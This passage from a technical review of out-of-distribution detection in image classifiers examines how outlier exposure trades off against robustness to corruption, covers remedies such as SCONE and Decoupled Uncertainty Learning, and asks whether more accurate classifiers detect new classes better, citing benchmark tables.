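Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images, a value at which accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

The energy-based variant penalises outliers whose energy score S is too high and familiar images whose score is too low. With typical settings, the extra loss is

average of max(0, S(x′) − 7)² over outliers + average of max(0, 25 − S(x))² over familiar images

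An outlier with an energy score of 10 adds 9 to the sum in the first average, while one with a score of 5 adds nothing. This loss tends to even out the class probabilities, though it does not require them to be equal. Its gradient for each logit is proportional to the probability of that class, so training lowers the largest logit fastest.

### Why the uncertainty spreads

The penalty applies only to outliers, but the network uses the same weights for every image. It can separate outliers from familiar images by any difference between them, not only class. Outliers often come from another source, so they may also be blurrier, grainier or more compressed. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions for grainy outliers will probably also do so for grainy photos of a familiar class, such as dogs. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem with text, and detection improved significantly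 after they processed the outliers to look more like the familiar text.

If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the predicted label is still "dog". But the gap between the "dog" and "cat" logits shrinks from 2.9 to 0.4, so a much smaller disturbance can change the label. Clean images keep a large gap because the classification loss trains on them directly, which would explain why the problem does not show up in clean accuracy.

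### How large the cost is

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, measured detection and robustness on the same networks. For the CIFAR datasets they fine-tuned a Wide ResNet with outliers from either ImageNet-RC, a reduced-resolution copy of ImageNet, or TIN-597. For ImageNet-200 they used a ResNet-18, with the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers. They tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the test images.

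| Familiar data | Outliers | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | Ordinary | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | Uniform outputs | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | Energy | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Uniform outputs | 95.94% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Energy | 95.38% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
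| CIFAR-100 | None | Ordinary | 80.99% | 55.95% | 74.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Uniform outputs | 80.21% | 45.48% | 22.29% |
| ImageNet-200 | None | Ordinary | 85.15% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| ImageNet-200 | 800 other classes | Uniform outputs | 84.92% | 74.75% | 53.62% |

On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, training for uniform outputs lowered the FPR95 by 35 points but also lowered accuracy under noise by 15 points. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The standard deviation of the noisy accuracy across five runs was 3.9 points, so the 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

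On ImageNet-200, training on outliers did almost no harm under corruption, but most of its benefit to detection also disappeared. It lowered the FPR95 by less than five points, and the maximum logit of the ordinary network gave a slightly lower FPR95, 51.6%, without any outliers. Perhaps the network could not use image quality as a cue, since the familiar images and the outliers came from the same collection. It may also have learned little from the outliers. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and it also used a different network.

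Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC:

| Weight, uniform outputs | Error under noise | FPR95 | Weight, energy | Error under noise | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% | 0 | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% | 0.0001 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% | 0.001 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% | 0.01 | 16.4% | 8.2% |
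| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% | 0.1 | 24.4% | 6.1% |

For uniform outputs, the smallest weight achieves most of the improvement in detection and lowers accuracy by four points. Making the penalty a thousand times heavier lowers accuracy by five more points and reduces the FPR95 by less than three. With the energy loss, a weight of 0.001 reduces the FPR95 by seven points and accuracy by less than one. Choosing the weight on corrupted validation images could therefore avoid much of the damage. The sweep is better evidence for this pattern than for the exact values, because its results differ from those of the main experiment at the same weights. At a weight of 0.5, for example, the main experiment has an error of 27.4%.

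### Which corruptions suffer

Results for 15 kinds of corruption show that the cost is very uneven. These are error rates on CIFAR-10, with uniform-output training in the last two columns:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ImageNet-RC outliers | TIN-597 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 52.0% |
| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 56.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 53.4% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
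| Frost | 18.0% | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 41.3% |
| Fog | 9.6% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

Outlier exposure raised the error most under noise, glass blur and frost, had little effect under brightness changes, and helped slightly under contrast changes. Which corruptions became harder also depended on the outliers used. With TIN-597, the error under JPEG compression more than doubled, while with ImageNet-RC it rose by less than three percentage points. The TIN-597 images may contain compression artifacts that CIFAR-10 images lack, and the network may have learned to treat those artifacts as a sign of an outlier. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure lowered the average error over the 15 corruptions from 57.9% to 57.1%.

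Rising uncertainty does not explain all of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images before and after training with the energy loss. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier set, entropy rose from 0.11 to 1.05 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30). With TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, yet accuracy under noise still fell by almost four points. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the features as well as the confidence of the predictions.

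Li and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks with and without TIN-597 outliers, using three random seeds for each setup. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, but it lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. The covariate-shift tests included the same 15 corruptions and two other collections of photographs, STL-10 and CINIC-10, that share classes with CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images also fell significantly, unlike in the fine-tuned networks.

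The losses on STL-10 and CINIC-10 show that the problem also occurs without artificial corruption. But both datasets include photographs from ImageNet, which is also the source of the outliers. A network that had learned to be uncertain about images that look like downscaled ImageNet photographs would do badly on both datasets for that reason alone.

### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues argue that the conflict is built into the training objective, and they support this with a theorem. Let G be the average cross-entropy on corrupted images of familiar classes, and let u be the uniform-output penalty from before, now averaged over images of new classes. Then

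G ≥ C − √2 · average of √(u(x) − log K) − 2d

When d is small, the closer a network comes to uniform outputs on new classes, the higher its minimum loss on corrupted familiar images. Here d measures how differently networks of a given type can treat the two groups of images. Two networks' disagreement on an image is the total variation distance between their predictions. Over all pairs of such networks, d is the largest amount by which a pair's average disagreement on the corrupted images exceeds its average disagreement on the new classes.

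The proof has three steps:

1. Low u means that the predictions on new classes are close to uniform.
2. If d is small, the predictions on corrupted images must then be close to uniform as well.
3. Predictions close to uniform are far from the correct labels, so the cross-entropy is high.

If each image has one correct label and some network of this type gives all classes equal probability on every input, the constant C is 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes. The bound is then positive only if d is below 0.4.

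The theorem limits cross-entropy, not accuracy. For every input, a network could give the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine just under 0.10. Its cross-entropy would be 2.2, close to that of guessing, but its accuracy would be 100%. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why accuracy fell from 87% to 73%.

The condition on d is a bigger limitation. Suppose some network did both tasks perfectly, giving correct answers with full certainty on corrupted images and uniform outputs on new classes. With ten classes, its outputs would differ from those of a network that is uniform on every input by 0.9 on the corrupted images and by 0 on the new classes, so d would be at least 0.9. The right-hand side of the inequality would then be at most 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which constrains nothing. The theorem therefore constrains anything only if no network of the type can do both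 tasks, which is the point in dispute.

Zhang and colleagues argue that d is small because new classes are so diverse that some images will closely resemble familiar ones. They show pairs of look-alike photographs, but d depends on averages over whole distributions, so a few close pairs do not make it small. The theorem also covers only detectors that need uniform class probabilities on unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to a detector with its own output branch.

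### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A system in use receives many images that nobody has labelled. WOODS, the method of *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), uses them in place of a separate outlier collection. It assumes that they are a mixture of familiar images and new classes, and solves a constrained problem:

- minimise the share of deployment images that the detector accepts
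- flag at most 5% of the labelled training images
- keep the classification loss below a set limit

The familiar images in the mixture look just like the training images, so the detector cannot reject them without also flagging too many training images. It therefore learns to reject mainly the new classes. Corrupted familiar images look different from the training images, so the limit on flagged training images does not stop the detector from rejecting them.

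Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, using deployment data that were 50% noisy CIFAR-10 images, 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 10% images of house numbers. Accuracy on the noisy images was 75.1% with ordinary training, 52.8% with WOODS and 37.6% with outlier exposure, which treated the whole mixture as outliers.

Their own method, SCONE, adds a margin. WOODS flags an image if its energy score is below zero and requires training images only to score above zero. SCONE keeps that threshold but requires training images to score above a higher value, such as 10. Noisy images with similar features should then also score above zero, and the correct class should still score well above the others.

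Bai and colleagues prove a simplified version for two classes with logits a/2 and −a/2. Suppose every corrupted image lies within a distance δ of a familiar image of the same class, and a move of that length changes a by less than Lδ. If the familiar images have the correct label and an energy score above log 2 + Lδ/2, then |a| is greater than Lδ, so the corruption cannot reverse the sign of a and the label stays correct. They also state that the detector accepts the corrupted image, but the energy score in this model is at least log 2 for every input. A detector with its threshold at zero therefore accepts everything, including new classes, so the proof supports only the claim about accuracy.

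The experiments show a trade. As the required energy score rose from 0 to 10, accuracy under noise rose from 52.8% to 84.7%, but the FPR95 rose from 2.1% to 10.9%. A requirement of 20 brought no more accuracy and raised the FPR95 to 19.0%. The results also depended on how many of the deployment images were noisy:

| Noisy share of deployment data | Accuracy under noise, WOODS | Accuracy under noise, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
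|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.3% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 65.6% | 80.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 86.2% | 1.8% | 13.7% |

With no noisy images in the mixture, WOODS was slightly more accurate under noise than ordinary training, so learning to reject house numbers did not reduce accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell when WOODS also learned to reject noisy images of familiar classes. SCONE had almost no advantage without noisy images in the mixture, because its gain depends on seeing the corruption before the test. Both methods also trained on the same kind of new class they later had to detect, which makes detection easier than training on a general outlier collection does.

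On 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE had higher accuracy under noise than WOODS (65.3% versus 44.5%), but also a higher FPR95 (27.1% versus 10.5%). Both methods need the original labelled data, stored deployment images that include new classes, and further training. SCONE also needs the corrupted images to be close to the familiar ones in feature space.

### Raising one kind of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, which does not train the network to make uniform predictions. The network outputs a positive number αᵢ for each class i, and the predicted probability of that class is αᵢ divided by the total over all classes. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The distribution is narrower when the total is larger.

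For example, the outputs (90, 10) and (9, 1) both predict "dog" with a probability of 0.9. The distribution of that probability has a standard deviation of 0.03 for the first and 0.09 for the second. This spread reflects what the paper calls distributional uncertainty, and it can grow while the prediction stays the same.

The method starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with

classification loss on familiar images + average over outliers of [λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p‖p₀)]

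Here h is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures its spread, and p is the prediction. h₀ and p₀ are the values of h and p before fine-tuning. The middle term pushes h up until it exceeds h₀ by a margin m, and the last term penalises any change in the prediction.

On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC outliers, the method reached 88.01% accuracy under noise and an FPR95 of 5.89%, compared with 87.35% and 41.96% for ordinary training. The difference in accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs, so the method preserved robustness rather than improving it. Its average error over the 15 corruptions was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary training. Energy training still detected new classes better, with an FPR95 of 3.61%. On ImageNet-200, the method raised accuracy under noise to 75.59% and lowered the FPR95 to 49.14%.

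The Dirichlet distribution may not be essential. Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary energy training with the added term that keeps predictions fixed, and got nearly the same result, with 87.45% accuracy and 6.17% FPR95. This makes sense because the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which training can lower on outliers without flattening the predictions. The softmax score doesn't depend on that level, so training can lower it only by flattening them. Adding the same term to uniform-output training restored accuracy to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose to 29.56%.

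Noise still affects the score. After training with the method, the entropy h on CIFAR-10 images rose from −21.2 without noise to −14.6 under the heaviest noise. The detector may therefore flag a noisy image of a dog that the classifier labels correctly.

Aldomà and colleagues doubt that dividing uncertainty into parts gives stable signals when the distribution changes. They criticize the usual division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so their objection applies to Decoupled Uncertainty Learning only by analogy. That method also uses outliers to train its two parts to separate, rather than relying on them to separate by themselves. It still depends on how well those outliers represent the unfamiliar images it will be given.

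### How well the results hold up

The evidence that outlier exposure hurts performance under corruption is stronger than the evidence for the remedies. Li and colleagues found this harm in 2025 with a different network and training procedure, whereas the gains reported for SCONE and Decoupled Uncertainty Learning come from the papers that introduced them. The comparison between those two methods is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues ran SCONE without any corrupted deployment images, which left it little to learn from. It reached only 78.8% under noise.

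*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes WOODS in a comparison of detectors for plant diseases. Its deployment data combine plant images held out from training with unrelated photographs. The comparison is a useful test of detection outside the standard datasets, but it does not test the conflict that SCONE addresses because the data include no deliberately corrupted plant images.

### Outliers altered by an attacker

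An attacker can also change an image so that the detector accepts it. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) survey defences against such changes. They call a detector robust if no change δ up to size ε affects its decision, so that it still accepts a slightly altered image of a dog and still flags a slightly altered image of an aeroplane.

One family of defences extends outlier exposure. For each outlier, training looks for the small change that makes the network most confident, and then teaches the network to be uncertain about the altered image. With the penalty u, this means minimising

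average over outliers of the largest u(x′ + δ), for all δ of size at most ε

DAL searches for difficult outliers in a similar way. Here too, the changes must be too small to reach the familiar images.

Resistance to these changes does not imply robustness to ordinary corruption. Attackers usually make only changes that people cannot see, while heavy noise or blur alters an image far more. Training for uncertainty in a region around each outlier might further reduce performance on corrupted familiar images. Adversarial training on the familiar images works in the opposite direction, because it teaches the network to keep the correct label throughout a small region around each one.

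## Do more accurate or more robust classifiers detect better?

A network can become more accurate, or more robust to corruption, without training on unfamiliar classes. Several studies found that better classifiers also detect new classes better, so improving a classifier might improve detection without separate work. A 2026 comparison that kept the architecture fixed found this pattern only up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. Above that level, detection depended more on the training recipe than on the resulting accuracy.

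### The case for a good classifier

In open-set recognition, a classifier trains on some of a dataset's classes and must flag images from the others. The task is similar to near-OOD detection because the unseen images usually come from the same collection as the training images. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether specialised methods for this task beat a well-trained ordinary classifier.

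Researchers in one study trained a small convolutional network on several datasets, using an ordinary loss and two specialised ones. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unseen ones had a correlation of 0.95. Much of this correlation may only reflect how hard the datasets are. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and unseen digits are easy to flag, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

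Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by using only ImageNet. They tested pretrained networks with various architectures on two sets of 1,000 unseen classes. The correlation was 0.88 for classes close to the known ones in ImageNet's category tree and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

They then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose from a previously published 0.577 to 0.827, and the maximum logit reached 0.830. Averaged over six benchmarks, the maximum logit beat the best specialised methods by 0.7 points. The strongest specialised method they retrained with the same improvements only matched the maximum logit, so better general training may account for many of the gains credited to specialised methods.

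Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, cross-entropy is lowest for a calibrated classifier. They infer that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so low confidence from these networks should be a better sign of a new class.

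The last step is weak because calibration concerns only the known classes. A pet classifier could be perfectly calibrated on pets and still confidently label an aeroplane as a pet. Calibration also has little bearing on detection by maximum logit, because halving every logit changes a network's calibration but leaves the ranking of images by maximum logit unchanged.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, extended the comparison to 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using softmax confidence as the detection score. They built a separate test for each network from classes in the larger ImageNet-21k. They measured the difficulty of each class by the network's average confidence on 150 images from that class. They then sorted the classes by difficulty, chose groups of 1,000 classes at eleven difficulty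 levels, and tested the network on 50 other images from each class.

More accurate networks again tended to detect better. All of them did worse as the difficulty rose, and they were close to chance at the hardest level. Some new classes were too hard for every network. For example, all 525 labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly pictures as monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble. Each network gets its own test, so two networks at the same difficulty level may be tested on different classes. The results therefore compare how each network performs on the classes that are hard for it.

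### Augmentations that seemed to help everything

The 2022 paper on PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals, reported that the method improved calibration, anomaly detection and performance on corrupted images together. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested PixMix and five other augmentations in OpenOOD v1.5 and concluded that augmentations help detection, particularly when combined with a strong post-hoc detector.

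Zhang and colleagues' best example is AugMix on the full ImageNet. It raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.760 to 0.775 with the maximum softmax probability and from 0.782 to 0.822 with ASH, the highest near-OOD result in the benchmark. They suggest, but did not test, that varied training images make a network rely less on spurious cues, such as fine grain, that unfamiliar images may also contain.

The results on ImageNet-200 are less favourable. With ASH, only AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC, from 0.824 to 0.829, and the other five augmentations lowered it. RegMixup raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.841 but lowered ASH's to 0.794. These results deserve more weight than those on the full ImageNet because they average three training runs per recipe, while most of the ImageNet results come from a single ready-made network.

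### One architecture trained 56 ways

Krumpl and colleagues removed differences in architecture and training data by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet. Besides the standard baseline, the set includes:

- 22 networks trained with various augmentations
- 15 from a series of adversarial training runs
- 10 trained with modern recipes designed for high accuracy, including torchvision v2
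- 7 trained with contrastive or other self-supervised methods
- 1 with frozen random filters

They applied 21 detectors to each network and retuned the detectors' settings. The eight OOD test sets ranged from similar object classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Detection improved with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly as accuracy rose further (−0.082). The correlation over the whole range was 0.04, which does not show either trend.

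These correlations treat each combination of network, detector and type of OOD data as a separate point, so differences between detectors and test sets hide the differences between networks. Averaging the published AUROCs for each network gives a rank correlation of about 0.76 up to the baseline and −0.58 from the baseline upwards. The decline among accurate networks is therefore much clearer than in the original correlation of −0.082.

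Accuracy itself may not cause better detection. Krumpl and colleagues found a significant correlation between accuracy and AUROC among the adversarially trained networks, but not within the augmentation, self-supervised or modern-recipe groups. The pattern across all 56 networks therefore comes largely from differences between groups. Adversarial training produces many of the inaccurate networks, and the modern recipes produce the most accurate ones.

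This is clearer for individual recipes. The AUROC values below are averages over all detectors and test sets, and calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 3.6% | 0.891 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 0.897 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 2.7% | 0.895 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.9% | 2.8% | 0.886 |
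| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4% | 1.5% | 0.881 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2% | 2.2% | 0.873 |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 0.797 |
| timm A3 | 77.5% | 6.6% | 0.791 |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 8.7% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 43.8% | 0.757 |
| torchvision v2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 0.743 |

Classifiers trained with AugMix, mixup and A3 (a recipe from the timm library of image models) all have an accuracy of about 77.5%, but their AUROCs range from 0.791 to 0.897. A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.09 in AUROC. PixMix improved calibration, as its paper had reported, but not average detection.

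Only AugMix and AutoAugment had a higher average AUROC than the baseline, and only slightly. The study has just one network per recipe, so it cannot measure how much results vary between training runs. Four networks from the adversarial series allow a rough estimate of this variation, because their training allowed either no pixel changes or extremely small ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.884 to 0.889, and AugMix's lead of less than 0.007 is hardly larger than that 0.005 spread.

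Calibration was only weakly related to detection, with a rank correlation of −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC. Mixup and torchvision v2 do poorly on both measures, which fits Vaze and colleagues' explanation. However, A3 is much better calibrated than mixup but detects worse.

### Which detectors hold up

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD data explained 34.2%, the training recipe 9.7% and the detector 7.1%. The interaction between recipe and detector explained 21.1%, more than their separate shares combined. This interaction means that a recipe's effect depends on the detector. For example, RegMixup helped the softmax score on ImageNet-200 but harmed ASH. All these shares depend on which networks the study includes, and would change if fewer of them were adversarially trained.

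ReAct, ASH and SCALE achieved their best or nearly best results on the baseline network. The same was true of two weaker detectors, DICE, which keeps only the most important weights in the final layer, and GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients. Krumpl and colleagues infer that the designers of these methods tuned them to plain training. SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, because it does so well on networks that suit it.

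GRAM, with an average rank of 6.54, was more dependable. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the baseline. The drop was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures how far an image's features are from the classifier's decision boundaries. GEN and GRAM barely declined among the most accurate networks. For a network trained with strong augmentation or regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM.

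The implementation matters too. In OpenOOD v1.5, GRAM was among the worst detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50, with AUROCs of 0.617 on near-OOD and 0.797 on far-OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues used a different version, which follows the original method and uses the intermediate layers. GRAM averaged about 0.90 in their tests, though on a different mix of test sets.

### Robustness instead of clean accuracy

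All these comparisons plot detection against accuracy on ordinary test images, which is a poor measure of robustness, as AugMix's results on CIFAR-10 showed.

The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a small comparison with robustness. For full-spectrum detection, they report each network's accuracy on a pool of 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and about 50,000 shifted images. The shifted images are corrupted photographs, artworks and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. Removing the ordinary photographs' share gives an estimate for the shifted images alone:

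shifted accuracy ≈ (95 × pooled accuracy − 45 × ordinary accuracy) / 50

For the baseline, this is (95 × 54.35 − 45 × 76.18)/50, or 34.7%. The table lists these estimates next to the standard detection results, in which all the familiar images are ordinary.

| Training | Accuracy, shifted images | Softmax, near-OOD | ASH, near-OOD | ASH, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.7% | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
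| RandAugment | 36.4% | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.950 |
| RegMixup | 36.5% | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.954 |
| Style transfer | 38.1% | 0.758 | 0.782 | 0.949 |
| PixMix | 39.1% | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.922 |
| AugMix | 39.3% | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.961 |
| DeepAugment | 40.8% | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.939 |

More robust networks tended to be slightly better at near-OOD detection, where the rank correlation between shifted accuracy and AUROC is 0.46 for the softmax score and 0.54 for ASH. On far-OOD data, the correlation for ASH is −0.36. With only seven networks, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero. DeepAugment produced the most robust network but lowered ASH's far-OOD AUROC by almost two points. AugMix improved robustness and all three detection results.

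Robustness to malicious changes has a clearer relationship with detection. Krumpl and colleagues include a series of adversarially trained networks that differ in ε, the permitted size of the pixel changes, here measured as the length of the vector of changes:

| Permitted change ε | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 0.889 | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.875 | 48.1% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 0.860 | 51.6% |
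| 3 | 62.9% | 0.799 | 65.7% |
| 5 | 56.2% | 0.745 | 71.3% |

Training against larger changes made detection steadily worse. Another series, which limited the change to each pixel, ended with an AUROC of 0.706. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training compresses the gaps between logits, which would weaken scores that rely on a high peak. Adversarial training may also make the features less sensitive to differences that would reveal a new class. The study did not separate these possible causes or measure how well each network resisted attacks.

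### Why the studies disagree

The choice of score accounts for part of the disagreement. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, A_c the AUROC for separating OOD images from correctly classified familiar images, and A_w the same for misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is then

AUROC = a · A_c + (1 − a) · A_w

In the comparison of 56 networks, A_c and A_w averaged 0.907 and 0.677 for the maximum softmax probability. If they stayed at those values, raising accuracy from 60% to 76% would raise the AUROC by 0.16 × 0.23, or 3.7 points, even if the network handled unfamiliar images no better. For GRAM, A_c and A_w are nearly equal, so the same change would add almost nothing. Galil and colleagues drew their main conclusions from the softmax score, which benefits most from this effect.

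It does not explain everything, however. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they looked at correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. The effect is also too small to explain the results of adversarial training. A 20-point fall in accuracy would lower the softmax score's AUROC by about 4.5 points, but with adversarial training the average AUROC over all detectors fell by more than 14 points.

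The source of the unseen images also matters. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup and tested them on six other datasets. In separate open-set tests, they used networks trained on only some of a dataset's classes.

| Measure | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Other datasets, softmax | 0.934 | 0.878 |
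| Other datasets, energy | 0.945 | 0.835 |
| Open-set tests, softmax | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| Open-set tests, energy | 0.903 | 0.906 |

Mixup made images from other datasets much harder to detect but had almost no effect in the open-set tests, although Wang and colleagues write that it harms both. Vaze and colleagues used mainly open-set tests, and a study that used only those could miss this kind of damage. The 2026 comparison gives considerable weight to images from other datasets, and its results varied most between networks on the digits, clothing pictures and synthetic images.

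Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and detection are positively related on small datasets and inversely related on large ones. Their CIFAR-10 averages do not fit the claim about small datasets. Of three training methods, the ordinary loss gave the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC with the maximum logit as the detection score, while outlier exposure gave the highest AUROC. Three training methods provide only weak evidence either way.

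Studies also disagree on whether transformers detect better than other networks. Zhang and colleagues expected two transformers with accuracies above 81% to detect better than a ResNet-50 with 76%, but found no clear advantage. Methods that reshape activations again did much worse on the transformers, but the relative Mahalanobis score did better. Galil and colleagues, using the softmax score, found that a group of vision transformers outperformed all other networks. Pretraining may have contributed to this result, since the new classes in their test came from ImageNet-21k. Vaze and colleagues tested a vision transformer that had already seen the supposedly new categories during pretraining on that dataset.

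The studies also cover different ranges of accuracy. A network that classifies poorly may lack features needed for both classification and detection, so improving it can help with both. In the 2026 comparison, training a network with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method, for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and AUROC from 0.841 to 0.856. Many of the recipes that beat the baseline's accuracy do so with mixup, CutMix or label smoothing, which can shrink the logits of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

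### Why a correlation does not predict the effect of training

A correlation across networks describes which networks tend to detect well. It does not predict what happens when a designer changes the training of one network. Suppose a small and a large network each train with and without mixup, with these invented results:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Small, plain | 70% | 0.80 |
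| Small, mixup | 72% | 0.77 |
| Large, plain | 80% | 0.90 |
| Large, mixup | 82% | 0.87 |

Accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.88 across the four networks, but mixup raises accuracy and lowers AUROC in both pairs. The correlation is positive only because the larger networks score higher on both measures. The near-perfect correlation among ResNets may have a similar cause, since they differ mainly in depth.

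Accuracy and AUROC can also change together because something else affects both, even if neither affects the other. In the adversarial series, they fall together because ε affects both. Raising accuracy another way, such as with CutMix, would not necessarily restore the AUROC.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are better evidence, and their results vary. Galil and colleagues found that knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, consistently improved detection over otherwise identical training. In the 2026 comparison, doubling the length of PixMix training raised accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered average AUROC by about the same amount. For AugMix, the fairest test is on ImageNet-200, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.0%, and near-OOD AUROC rose by 0.15 points with the softmax score and 0.5 points with ASH. These AUROC gains are small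 but larger than the variation between the baseline's training runs.

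## Testing detection and robustness together

Most studies measure robustness on altered images and detection on new classes, in separate tests. A deployed system receives both, so if it was trained on dogs but not aeroplanes, it has to accept a blurred dog and flag an aeroplane with the same threshold. Full-spectrum detection, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests this by counting altered images of familiar classes as familiar. Most detectors do much worse on this test because they give many altered images scores as low as those of new classes.

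### How far detectors fall

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues keep the new classes of the standard ImageNet test and add about 50,000 images of the familiar classes. About 30,000 are renditions from ImageNet-R, and the rest are corrupted or newly collected photographs. A detector should accept all of them as familiar, along with 45,000 ordinary photographs.

For a standard ResNet-50, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD data and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD data. Most other methods also lost more than 0.10 on near-OOD data.

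These values still understate the problem, because almost half of the familiar images are ordinary photographs. Since AUROC compares random pairs of images, the full-spectrum value is a weighted average:

full-spectrum AUROC = (45/95) × AUROC for ordinary images + (50/95) × AUROC for altered images

With the softmax score's near-OOD values, the last term is (95 × 0.608 − 45 × 0.760)/50, or 0.47. An altered picture of a familiar class therefore ranks above a picture of a similar new class slightly less than half the time.

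Guglielmo and Masana report full-spectrum results for more than 20 detectors. The table gives averages over five OOD datasets for a ResNet-50, and the last column is calculated from those averages with the formula above. SHE, a detector from 2023, compares an image's features with a stored template for each class.

| Detector | Ordinary images | Full spectrum | Altered images, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
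| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.763 | 0.64 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.736 | 0.61 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.703 | 0.56 |
| SHE | 0.841 | 0.743 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.840 | 0.667 | 0.51 |
| GradNorm | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.826 | 0.663 | 0.52 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.816 | 0.677 | 0.55 |
| GRAM | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.63 |

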